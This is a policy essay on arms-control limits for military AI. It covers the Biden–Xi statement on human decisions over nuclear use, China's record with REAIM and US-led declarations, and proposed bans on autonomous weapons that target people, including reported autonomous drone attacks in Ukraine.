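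The vote is only modest evidence for that, because the states may have had other motives. RSIS suggests that nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American vote to President Trump's goal of global dominance in AI, though this does not explain why Britain and France voted the same way. Egypt, which supported the resolution, complained that its sponsors had already made it much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, who rejected it anyway.

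### A truism or a first fixed point?

The Lima statement is easy to dismiss because it rules out letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, which, as Perry World House noted, governments find easy to disavow. The centre's analysts think the military effects of AI depend mainly on how armed forces build it into their training, doctrine and routines. Rejecting AI in warning systems would be harder for governments, because it might mean giving up better information about an attack.

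On this view, Biden and Xi gave up something neither wanted, neither could verify the other's compliance, and most of the danger remained. Sullivan's own remarks support much of this.

The case for the statement rests on what it might make possible. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risks when they met in California in November 2023, but even if the statement was a truism, they took another year to make it together. The delay may reflect poor relations more than any difficulty with the wording.

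If a planner in either country later proposed letting software order a nuclear strike, opponents inside the government could also cite the sentence and object that their own president had publicly rejected the idea. The Geneva Protocol on gas gave armies a similar reference point, but it was also backed by the threat of retaliation, which the Lima statement lacks.

The principle has at least survived a change of government in Washington. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Less than a year later, Trump's diplomats joined Britain and France in repeating the broader 2022 commitment, in the statement that explained the three countries' votes against the UN resolution.

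The critics seem right about the statement's direct effect, since there is no sign that either country was about to do what it rules out. Its value as a first step depends on whether the two governments later discuss the use of AI in warnings and advice, where it is more likely to mislead a leader. Perry World House thinks agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. It has begun a project to look for measures both Beijing and Washington might accept.

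## Why did China accept the nuclear wording but not the US-led declarations?

Two months before the Lima meeting, China declined to endorse an international text with a longer version of the same nuclear promise. It does not seem to have publicly explained why it declined that text or why it accepted the promise in Lima. But the record of what it signed and refused between 2023 and 2026 is fairly clear and rules out some of the usual explanations.

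### What China signed and what it refused

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. It ended with a mild call to action (REAIM 2023), in which the endorsing governments undertook to keep humans responsible for decisions made with military AI and invited one another to draw up national strategies. The call does not mention nuclear weapons. China and the United States endorsed it, as did 55 other governments, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in an American journal of international law. Russia, which was not invited, was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not endorse it.

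At the same summit, the US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft included the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France had adopted in 2022, as DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported at the time. No other government publicly signed the draft. The United States negotiated the wording over the following months, and the nuclear sentence was removed. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many of the governments whose support it sought did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them.

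The final version of the declaration has ten measures. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) prints them in full with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and 54 by March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The South China Morning Post noted that China was absent.

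REAIM met again in Seoul in September 2024. Its closing text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), usually called the Blueprint for Action, restored the nuclear sentence. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint. The United States endorsed it but China did not, as Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel also attended without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

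The third REAIM summit took place after Lima, on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, does not mention nuclear weapons. About a third of the countries present agreed to it at the summit, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). By July, 45 countries had joined, including Britain, France and Pakistan (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). According to RSIS (2026), it was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

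| Date | Text | Nuclear wording | United States | China | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | None | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, final version | None | Yes | No | 54 by March 2024 |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions | Yes | No | 61 |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | 2 |
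| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | None | No | No | 45 by July 2026 |

Only one of the three texts that China refused came from Washington, so "US-led declarations" is a loose description. China's absence from the Political Declaration is not evidence that it disliked the nuclear wording, because that wording had been removed before other governments joined. Only the Seoul text can be compared directly with Lima.

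### The Seoul sentence and the Lima sentence

The nuclear wording is only part of one of the Seoul text's twenty paragraphs. Endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, as the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces the history of that commitment. The drafters added that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably reassured governments like those that had objected to the sentence a year earlier.

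The Seoul sentence therefore covers the steps before and after the leader's decision but does not name the decision itself, while the Lima wording covers only the decision. The Seoul drafters presumably took it for granted that a human would decide, but a very literal reader could find a gap there that the Lima wording closes.

The difference suggests that China was willing to make a promise about the final decision but not about the steps around it. Some evidence supports this. China is building satellites and radars to detect missile attacks, and sorting their signals is one of the more obvious military uses of AI. Chinese experts discuss how AI could improve situational awareness and missile targeting, according to RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0*. China also abstained in 2025 when the UN General Assembly voted to demand human control of nuclear command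 systems as a whole.

Comparing the two texts can't prove why China accepted one and refused the other. The text it refused had twenty paragraphs, any of which may have been the obstacle. Neither government has published drafts of the Lima statement, so it is unknown who shortened the sentence. American officials may have offered the short version from the start, since they wanted an agreement and their government had already made the longer promise.

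GZERO Media covered China's decision to stay out of the Seoul document in *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Ten weeks later, China made a nuclear commitment, which MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) called the first time China had made such a statement. In rejecting the long Seoul document, China had not necessarily rejected every sentence in it.

### The reasons Chinese officials and writers give

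The best-documented reason is China's preference for working through the United Nations. China signed the call to action in The Hague but recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Three years later, Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to A Coruña. According to the ministry's account, summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li supported the UN, called for rules based on broad consensus, and urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". The summary gives no official reason for China's refusal to join the declaration.

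Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, did offer reasons for China's position, which Geopolitechs also summarised. In Jin's account, China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had developed the technology early. It feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance, and it wanted room to develop and deploy its own systems as it caught up in military AI. Jin added two obstacles that Beijing and Washington shared: neither could verify the other's compliance, and the technology was moving faster than the rules. *Beijing Daily* belongs to the city's Communist Party committee, so its explanation is unlikely to offend the government, but it is a journalist's analysis, not a statement of policy.

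Jin's complaint about vagueness resembles the argument for bright lines, and the A Coruña text partly supports the complaint. Under REAIM (2026), the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the function, the technology, training, fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. But vagueness can't have been decisive for China, because it signed the even vaguer call to action in The Hague. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also spoke of the "responsible military use of AI" at a UN meeting, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

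China does have a stated policy of preferring the UN. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* describes a long-standing preference for multilateral treaties, which China repeated in that white paper in November 2025. But this preference is a poor guide to China's conduct. China took part in the summit in The Hague and made a private deal with Washington, and it did not support a UN resolution on nuclear command. It seems to use the argument about forums mainly when it has other objections to a text.

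### Was the nuclear line simply cheap?

Most outside analysts would probably first point out that China gave up little by accepting the nuclear wording, because the Party already wants people to decide on nuclear use. Authority over China's nuclear weapons is concentrated in the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and software able to launch a missile would take power away from the people at the top. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) surveys Chinese official, military and academic writing and identifies the primacy of Party-led human control as one of its three defining principles. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing also thinks about the security risks of AI in terms of the regime's survival.

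China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. All three of its arms control white papers, from 1995, 2005 and 2025, repeat the pledge, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. A country that fires only after an attack has less need for software that reacts within minutes.

Party control gives China a firmer reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons than its no-first-use pledge does. The pledge can also favor automation, because a state that will only retaliate has to be sure that somebody survives to give the order. That worry was behind the Soviet Perimeter system.

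The principle required little of China, but that does not fully explain why China accepted it in November 2024. It would have required just as little in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in California. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment, and China did not do so then. China also did not sign other texts that required little of it.

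China could also have signed the Political Declaration without changing much. The declaration is not binding, and its drafters qualified most of the measures with words such as "appropriate" and "relevant". It says states should make the methods and data behind their systems open to audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that only a state's own defence staff need be able to audit them. It also asks states to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, which a secretive military might dislike, but each government can decide what is appropriate. Something other than the burden of complying must therefore help to explain China's refusal.

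### Who wrote the text

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, gives the fullest account of why the source of a proposal matters. In Schelling's theory, rivals look for limits because each fears that the other will strike first out of fear. Wu's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (*International Security*, 2025) argues that this theory came from the experience of two roughly equal superpowers and does not fit China, which was much the weaker side for decades. China developed its own tradition, in which protecting military modernisation comes first, building capability matters more than reassuring rivals, and secrecy helps protect a small force.

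China's suspicion of arms control grew out of the nuclear test treaties. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) recounts how Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into the 1963 test ban before it had tested a weapon. Beijing called that treaty a "big fraud" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). China did sign the comprehensive test ban of 1996, after 45 tests compared with 1,050 by the United States. The treaty preserved that gap, along with China's disadvantage in technical knowledge. Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers write rules once they have what they need. The first Trump administration tried to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020 and failed. In Wu's view, such pressure confirms the suspicion that arms control is a political weapon.

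Wu's essay is about nuclear forces and does not discuss REAIM or the Lima statement, so applying it to them is an inference. Its argument fits the Political Declaration well. The United States, the leading country in military AI, wrote a list of good practices based on Pentagon policies and invited others to endorse it. In Lima, by contrast, two presidents agreed on one sentence and each government published it as its own. The statement did not limit any Chinese weapon or require China to reveal anything, so it avoided both things the tradition resists. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, favours this kind of direct channel, arguing that the two leading AI countries need a way to discuss how to maintain human control even while they compete.

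US authorship is a weaker explanation for China's refusals at the REAIM summits in Seoul and A Coruña. South Korea, an American ally, hosted the Seoul summit, and the nuclear sentence in its text was originally Western, so Beijing could have seen the whole document as indirectly American. That is less plausible for A Coruña, where the United States also refused to sign. Jin's broader complaint about Western dominance could explain all three refusals, but by the same reasoning China should also have refused at The Hague, where the Netherlands and South Korea were the hosts and China signed.

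### The end of Biden's term

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima, eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Perhaps China gave a departing president a small success that would do China no harm if Trump ignored it. Or perhaps Xi was addressing Trump, since he used the meeting to say that China was ready to work with the new administration. Biden's motives are better documented. According to MPR News, he wanted to stress stability during the transition and secure what he had gained in the relationship.

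The date fits this explanation, but almost any other outcome would have fit it too. If Xi had refused, analysts could have said he was saving the concession for Trump. The explanation also implies that China's interest would fade after Biden left office, but at least the language survived. The Chinese account of Xi's September 2026 visit to the White House, which Lonergan quotes, affirms that "AI must be kept under human control".

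Timing is a simpler and better-supported explanation. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. With those talks suspended, a meeting of the two presidents was one of the few places where they could reach an agreement, and both sides usually want something to announce after such a meeting. A single sentence about nuclear weapons was easy to prepare and announce.

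### Freedom to use AI in conventional war

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, some observers of the Seoul summit suspected that China stayed out to bring AI into its forces as fast as possible. Jin says much the same about A Coruña. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) notes that the Chinese military has set 2035 as a milestone for its modernisation. It also cites a Chinese article on how military AI is reshaping the balance between attack and defence. A promise about nuclear launch in November 2024 would not have slowed any of this work.

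If this explanation is right, China would accept a narrow nuclear limit and become less willing to sign general texts as they grew more detailed. The sequence of texts fits reasonably well. The call to action in The Hague contained little beyond appeals for dialogue and national strategies. The Seoul text added measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, and committed endorsers to further talks on testing, monitoring and accountability. In A Coruña, REAIM moved on to legal reviews of weapons, audit trails, incident reports and possible visits to facilities. These measures were all voluntary, but a Chinese officer could expect later texts to go further in the same direction.

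China therefore accepted the vaguest general text and the narrowest specific one, and refused the three in between. Neither text it accepted would have required its armed forces to do anything differently. This weakens the case that Lima shows rivals prefer bright lines, because China had accepted a general standard first. It began refusing only when other governments started to spell out what that standard required.

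China probably accepted the nuclear wording but not the US-led declarations mostly because it wants freedom in conventional war and distrusts rules written by stronger powers. It has not officially given either reason. The United States, which has a very different history and a large lead in military AI, also refused to sign in 2026, which weakens any explanation that relies on something peculiar to China.

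### The weapons China says it would ban

The wording of China's own proposal to limit autonomous weapons is the best evidence of how much freedom Beijing wants to keep. In 2016 China called at the CCW in Geneva for a binding protocol on the use of such weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation went further and said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this, since no other major military power supported a ban. But the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could go on developing and producing the weapons.

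The proposal also depended on what "fully autonomous" meant. A Chinese paper from the same month described the weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify, and a paper of July 2022 turned the description into two categories. States should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable kind has five basic features:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has some other sufficient means, to kill.
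2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use follows the law of war.

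The 2022 paper is most naturally read as saying that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, though it does not say so outright. If the first feature were enough alone, every rifle would be banned. The table applies the list to three existing weapons.

| Feature | Phalanx gun on automatic | Early Harpy drone | Anti-personnel landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
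| No human control during the task | No, a sailor supervises it | Yes, once launched | Yes, once laid |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Usually |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No, it looks for radars | Yes |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |

The landmine comes closest to having all five features, lacking only the ability to learn. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, has three. A modern drone with targeting software would usually escape the ban even more easily, because its makers design it to tell targets apart and its crew wants to be able to recall it. A weapon with all five features would have to kill indiscriminately, operate beyond its owners' control and develop in ways they had not foreseen, and no general would order one. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add very little to existing law.

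Most of the weapons that governments argue about also fall between the two Chinese categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". An early Harpy, for example, is selective about targets, so it is not unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it after launch, so it is not acceptable either. The paper does not settle what states should do about such a weapon.

A limit can be narrow without being a bright line. Like the Lima statement, China's proposed ban requires its armed forces to give up almost nothing, but it is much harder to apply. A rival would have to find out whether anyone could have stopped the weapon and whether it had learned more than its designers expected. The second question depends on what the designers had in mind, much like the test of intent in the ban on blinding lasers, and even a government that opened its laboratories might struggle to answer it.

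Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson say China uses ambiguity deliberately, to cooperate abroad while protecting its security. The phrase "human control" allows plenty of ambiguity. In March 2026, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said that all "relevant" weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The spokesperson was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted American companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. Although the statement sounds stricter than anything in American policy, a drone that picks its own targets could count as controlled under the 2022 paper if an operator can switch it off.

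No Chinese official has suggested that an off switch would be enough for nuclear weapons, and control over a decision means more than the ability to stop a machine. Still, the Lima statement relies on the same undefined phrase, and the Chinese paper shows how little that phrase can require.

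## Would a ban on autonomous weapons that target people work as a limit?

China's proposed ban is a poor bright line because a rival would have to find out what a weapon's designers expected of it. Other proposals would let a weapon find and attack missiles, radars or tanks by itself, but not people. This rule is easy to understand, and it would let armies keep most of the autonomous weapons they have used so far. They would still have to give up much more than they did under the Lima statement. In Ukraine both armies rely on small drones to kill soldiers, and jamming gives both a reason to make those drones autonomous.

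### Three versions of the ban

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, discussed a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in his book *Army of None* (2018) as a narrower alternative to banning all autonomous weapons. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he wrote that governments "could ban autonomous weapons that target people". He argued that an algorithm would have great difficulty telling a fighter with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one, and that the harm these weapons could do far exceeds their military value. He thought a ban on all autonomous weapons was probably futile because armies value them too highly.

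The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of war, wants more. In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) asked states for binding rules in three parts:

1. A prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A prohibition on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
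3. Limits on all other autonomous weapons. These would cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians. A human would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

Frank Sauer, a German researcher, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's announcement was "potentially game-changing" because the organization had greatly influenced the bans on landmines and blinding lasers. Another expert expected governments to start arguing about what "unpredictable" meant. That expectation was reasonable because the rules on unpredictability and supervision are general standards. Only the prohibition on attacking people comes close to a bright line.

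The computer scientist Stuart Russell came to think that early campaigners had made a strategic mistake by emphasising accidents, such as a robot shooting a child holding a toy gun, because a weapon that recognised its targets perfectly could be even worse. In his essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell argues that a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Factories could make such drones very cheaply, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Because nobody has to pilot or supervise them, their owner could launch them all at once.

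Russell calls autonomous weapons that target people "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". An attacker could program them to kill all the men and boys in a city, or everyone in an ethnic group. The attacker could increase the number of deaths from ten to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

Fitting a million drones in one container is at the edge of what is possible. A forty-foot container has about 67 cubic metres of space, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each drone. A drone that small could fly for only a few minutes, and a net or a closed window would stop many of them. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact size, because a container would still hold a hundred thousand drones if each took up ten times the space.

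Russell first worded the ban in 2013 as a rule for programmers: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." In late 2019 he met in Boston with a small group of supporters and opponents of a treaty. They considered a compromise that would require autonomous weapons to exceed a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small anti-personnel weapons. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thinks such a rule would be better than nothing but far from ideal.

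### Why rivals might accept it

Armies need autonomy most when a human would react too slowly. An anti-tank rocket fired from 300 metres away can arrive in a second or two. Countries have therefore fitted vehicles with defences that fire automatically, as Scharre explained in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). A soldier on foot needs perhaps twenty seconds to cross a hundred metres of open ground. An operator who spends five seconds looking at the screen will be too late to stop the rocket, but can usually still respond to the soldier in time.

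Speed is only one of the benefits supporters claim for autonomous weapons. The ICRC lists three others. The weapons can close off an area without soldiers to watch it, continue an attack when the enemy jams communications, and operate in greater numbers than human pilots could control. All three are as useful against infantry as against vehicles. So the military loss from the ban looks small only if armies want autonomy mainly for its speed, which is not the case in a war with heavy jamming.

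The argument about harm is more convincing. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains why attacks on people are hard to automate lawfully. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but there is no agreed way to surrender. Some governments read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A sensor may not be able to tell a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands from one about to shoulder it.

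Civilians raise a further problem, because they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him as a fighter if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but not if he wants to sell them for profit. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A person's status can also change within seconds, after the commander has switched the weapon on, whereas an enemy tank usually remains a lawful target.

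Governments have distinguished before between weapons used against people and weapons used against equipment. They banned bullets that explode inside the body and lasers designed to blind people, and most also banned mines that a person sets off. They kept explosive shells, lasers for use against equipment and anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC points out that the bans did not prevent armies from developing these anti-materiel versions. This makes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people easier to accept, although withdrawals from the mine treaty weaken the precedent.

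Russell also appeals to states' self-interest. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. By the same reasoning, the strongest powers have the most to lose from a cheap weapon that anybody can use to kill thousands. This argument works well for tiny drones in large swarms, but it gives an army at war much less reason to give up the larger drones it uses against enemy infantry.

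### Six hard cases

The table applies the proposals to six weapons and situations. The last column uses the minimum-size rule from the Boston meeting because Russell's original wording was written for programmers and would be hard to use in a treaty.

| Case | Scharre's ban | The ICRC's rules | Minimum-size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor | Allowed | Allowed, with supervision | Allowed |
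| Radar-hunting drone | Allowed | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
| Tank with a crew | Allowed | Allowed within limits | Allowed if the weapon is large enough |
| Truck carrying soldiers | Probably allowed | Not allowed for a civilian truck | Allowed if the weapon is large enough |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Drone that loses its link while attacking a chosen soldier | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

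A missile interceptor such as the Phalanx is the easiest case. It attacks missiles, which carry no people, and Russell excludes such defences from his concern. The case becomes difficult only if something other than a missile triggers the gun. A radar might classify a man flying a motorised paraglider as a slow aircraft, and the ship's officers could then say that their weapon had attacked an aircraft rather than a person.

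The Harpy drone hunts radars, and the ICRC counts military radars as objects that are military by nature, which puts them among the permitted targets. But the ICRC's 2021 position also calls for timely human intervention, which an early Harpy did not allow after launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". A Harpy that destroys itself when it finds no radar might therefore be acceptable, as long as its users kept it away from civilians.

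None of the proposals treats an attack on a crewed tank as an attack on people, even though the weapon will probably kill several. The ICRC says its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but are most acute when people are the target. The distinction can seem arbitrary to a tank crew, but it is fairly clear until they climb out. If a second drone then detects their body heat and dives at them beside the burning tank, it is attacking people, but its owner will say it was aiming at the tank.

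Scharre's ban and the ICRC's rules would treat a truck carrying soldiers differently. Scharre contrasts weapons that target people with those that target only vehicles or equipment, so a weapon that looks for trucks would seem to be legal. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. That would exclude a civilian truck, which is a military target only while soldiers are using it. A drone looking for that kind of truck could easily hit one full of fleeing civilians. An ordinary army truck falls between these cases, and the two sides might disagree about it.

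Smaller vehicles make the problem worse. Russian assault troops in Ukraine often ride motorcycles, and a drone that recognises motorcycles nominally attacks a vehicle but in practice kills the rider. A treaty could count a vehicle as an object only if it encloses its occupants, which would at least give engineers a criterion they can measure.

Scharre and the ICRC want to prohibit weapons like a border sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself. The minimum-size rule would not cover such a gun, because a fixed gun is large. In 2021 the ICRC knew of remote-controlled guns that automatically selected human targets at some borders and bases, though an operator still had to authorise the shot. Manufacturers had already offered versions that could fire without an operator's authorisation.

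This case is easy to classify but very hard to observe, since the difference may be one setting. The ICRC's wording, "designed or used", helps a little. It would make a gun with a built-in automatic mode for shooting people illegal even if nobody had switched the mode on, so inspectors could look for the mode before a war instead of waiting until someone was shot. A ban on use alone would let an army install the mode on all its guns and promise to leave it off.

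None of the proposals would prohibit an attack in which an operator marks a soldier on the screen, jamming cuts the drone's radio link during its dive, and software steers it for the last 300 metres. Scharre's 2017 article classes such a drone as a homing munition, and the ICRC agrees that "locking on" to a target already defined does not make a weapon autonomous.

But if the soldier runs behind a wall and two men come out on the other side, software that picks the nearer one has selected a target, and a legal attack has become illegal within about a second. The soldier might also raise his hands after the link has failed, when nobody can call off the drone. Negotiators could require a drone to break off when it loses its lock. They would then have to agree how long a target may be out of sight, and half a second behind a tree is hard to distinguish in principle from two seconds behind a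 wall.

Until recently, the Russian and Ukrainian armies used AI in drones only to hit targets that an operator had chosen, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a *New York Times* investigation. The most common military use of the technology would therefore be legal under every version of the ban, but a small software change could make it illegal.

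### Has practice already crossed the line?

The case for acting early used to rest on the claim that nobody had yet used autonomous weapons to target people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that no military had deployed fully autonomous weapons against people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use apart from anti-personnel landmines, which it describes as crude autonomous weapons. In October 2025 it still described its proposed ban as "grounded in present practice", in which autonomous weapons were used against objects rather than people.

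Some reports suggest that autonomous weapons have already been used in combat. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, but the investigators did not show that any drone had killed someone without an operator's approval. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but Scharre notes that nobody had independently verified this.

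New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a stronger claim. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front and attacked whatever they found in a chosen area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, adds that the drones destroyed a lorry.

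If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, these drones did what the ban would prohibit. They also attacked people and objects in the same mission, which suggests that the distinction made little difference to the software. But Kokhanovskyy's business supplied the technology, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, adds "if confirmed". A seller has a motive to exaggerate, though an ally of Ukraine might also have expected the story to do the country's reputation some harm.

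The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that its crew had programmed the approximate destination and that software chose the final target. They examined the wreck and others like it, including drones that had not exploded. The data on the chips was not encrypted, so they could see pictures taken during the flight and work out which objects the software had learned to recognise, including propane tanks.

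In Tu.no's summary, Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS, calls the drone's Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. The list of targets seems more important than the computer, which costs a few hundred dollars and could equally help a human pilot. The investigators work for one side in the war, but they had much more evidence to examine than a manufacturer's claims.

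A fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainians, and experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop (Ruberry 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). They may also have been the war's first civilian deaths from a completely AI-driven system (Yildirim 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have prohibited the attack, because the drone was looking for propane tanks. The ICRC's wider rules would have, since tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature.

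Someone has therefore probably let software choose people to kill in a trial, but there is no good evidence that any army does so regularly. The ICRC considers the best time for a ban to be before the first use. It is probably too late for that, but states could still ban these weapons before their use becomes routine.

### Relabelling a person as an object

Even if states agreed on the line, a drone unit could cross it by changing its software. Russell notes that by 2015 the software in self-driving cars could already track both people and vehicles. Programs that recognise one usually recognise the other. A careful army would want its anti-vehicle drones to recognise people, so that they could hold their fire when civilians were near. Somebody could then make the drones attack people by changing how the program responds when it recognises a person.

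A government could evade the ban without listing "person" as a target. Its engineers could program a drone to attack rifles, backpack radios or anything warm that moves within a set area, and officials could then say that it targets weapons, equipment or an area. Negotiators could close part of this loophole by counting an object as a person when someone is carrying or wearing it. They could also require every weapon to have a defined list of targets, which would rule out drones that attack everything in an area.

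Supporters of a ban can reply that relabelling leaves traces. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered the list of targets from the drones. It would also be suspicious if a series of lone soldiers were killed where jamming had blocked every radio. But encryption would have hidden the list, and an operator could have picked the same soldiers and killed them with a guided drone.

A technician in a drone unit may also be able to change a target list against orders. The enemy could then mistake one unit's indiscipline for government policy, a weakness Morrow found in the rules on prisoners of war. An army could reduce the risk by having a central office approve and lock all targeting software, though this would slow the constant updates that drone units depend on.

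### Soldiers and drone operators are now central targets

In February 2024, Scharre claimed that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would do far more harm than military good. The war in Ukraine has since made that claim harder to defend. Small drones now kill soldiers in trenches, on foot and on the way to the front. Jamming stops many of these drones by cutting the link to their operators, which a drone that chose its own target would not need.

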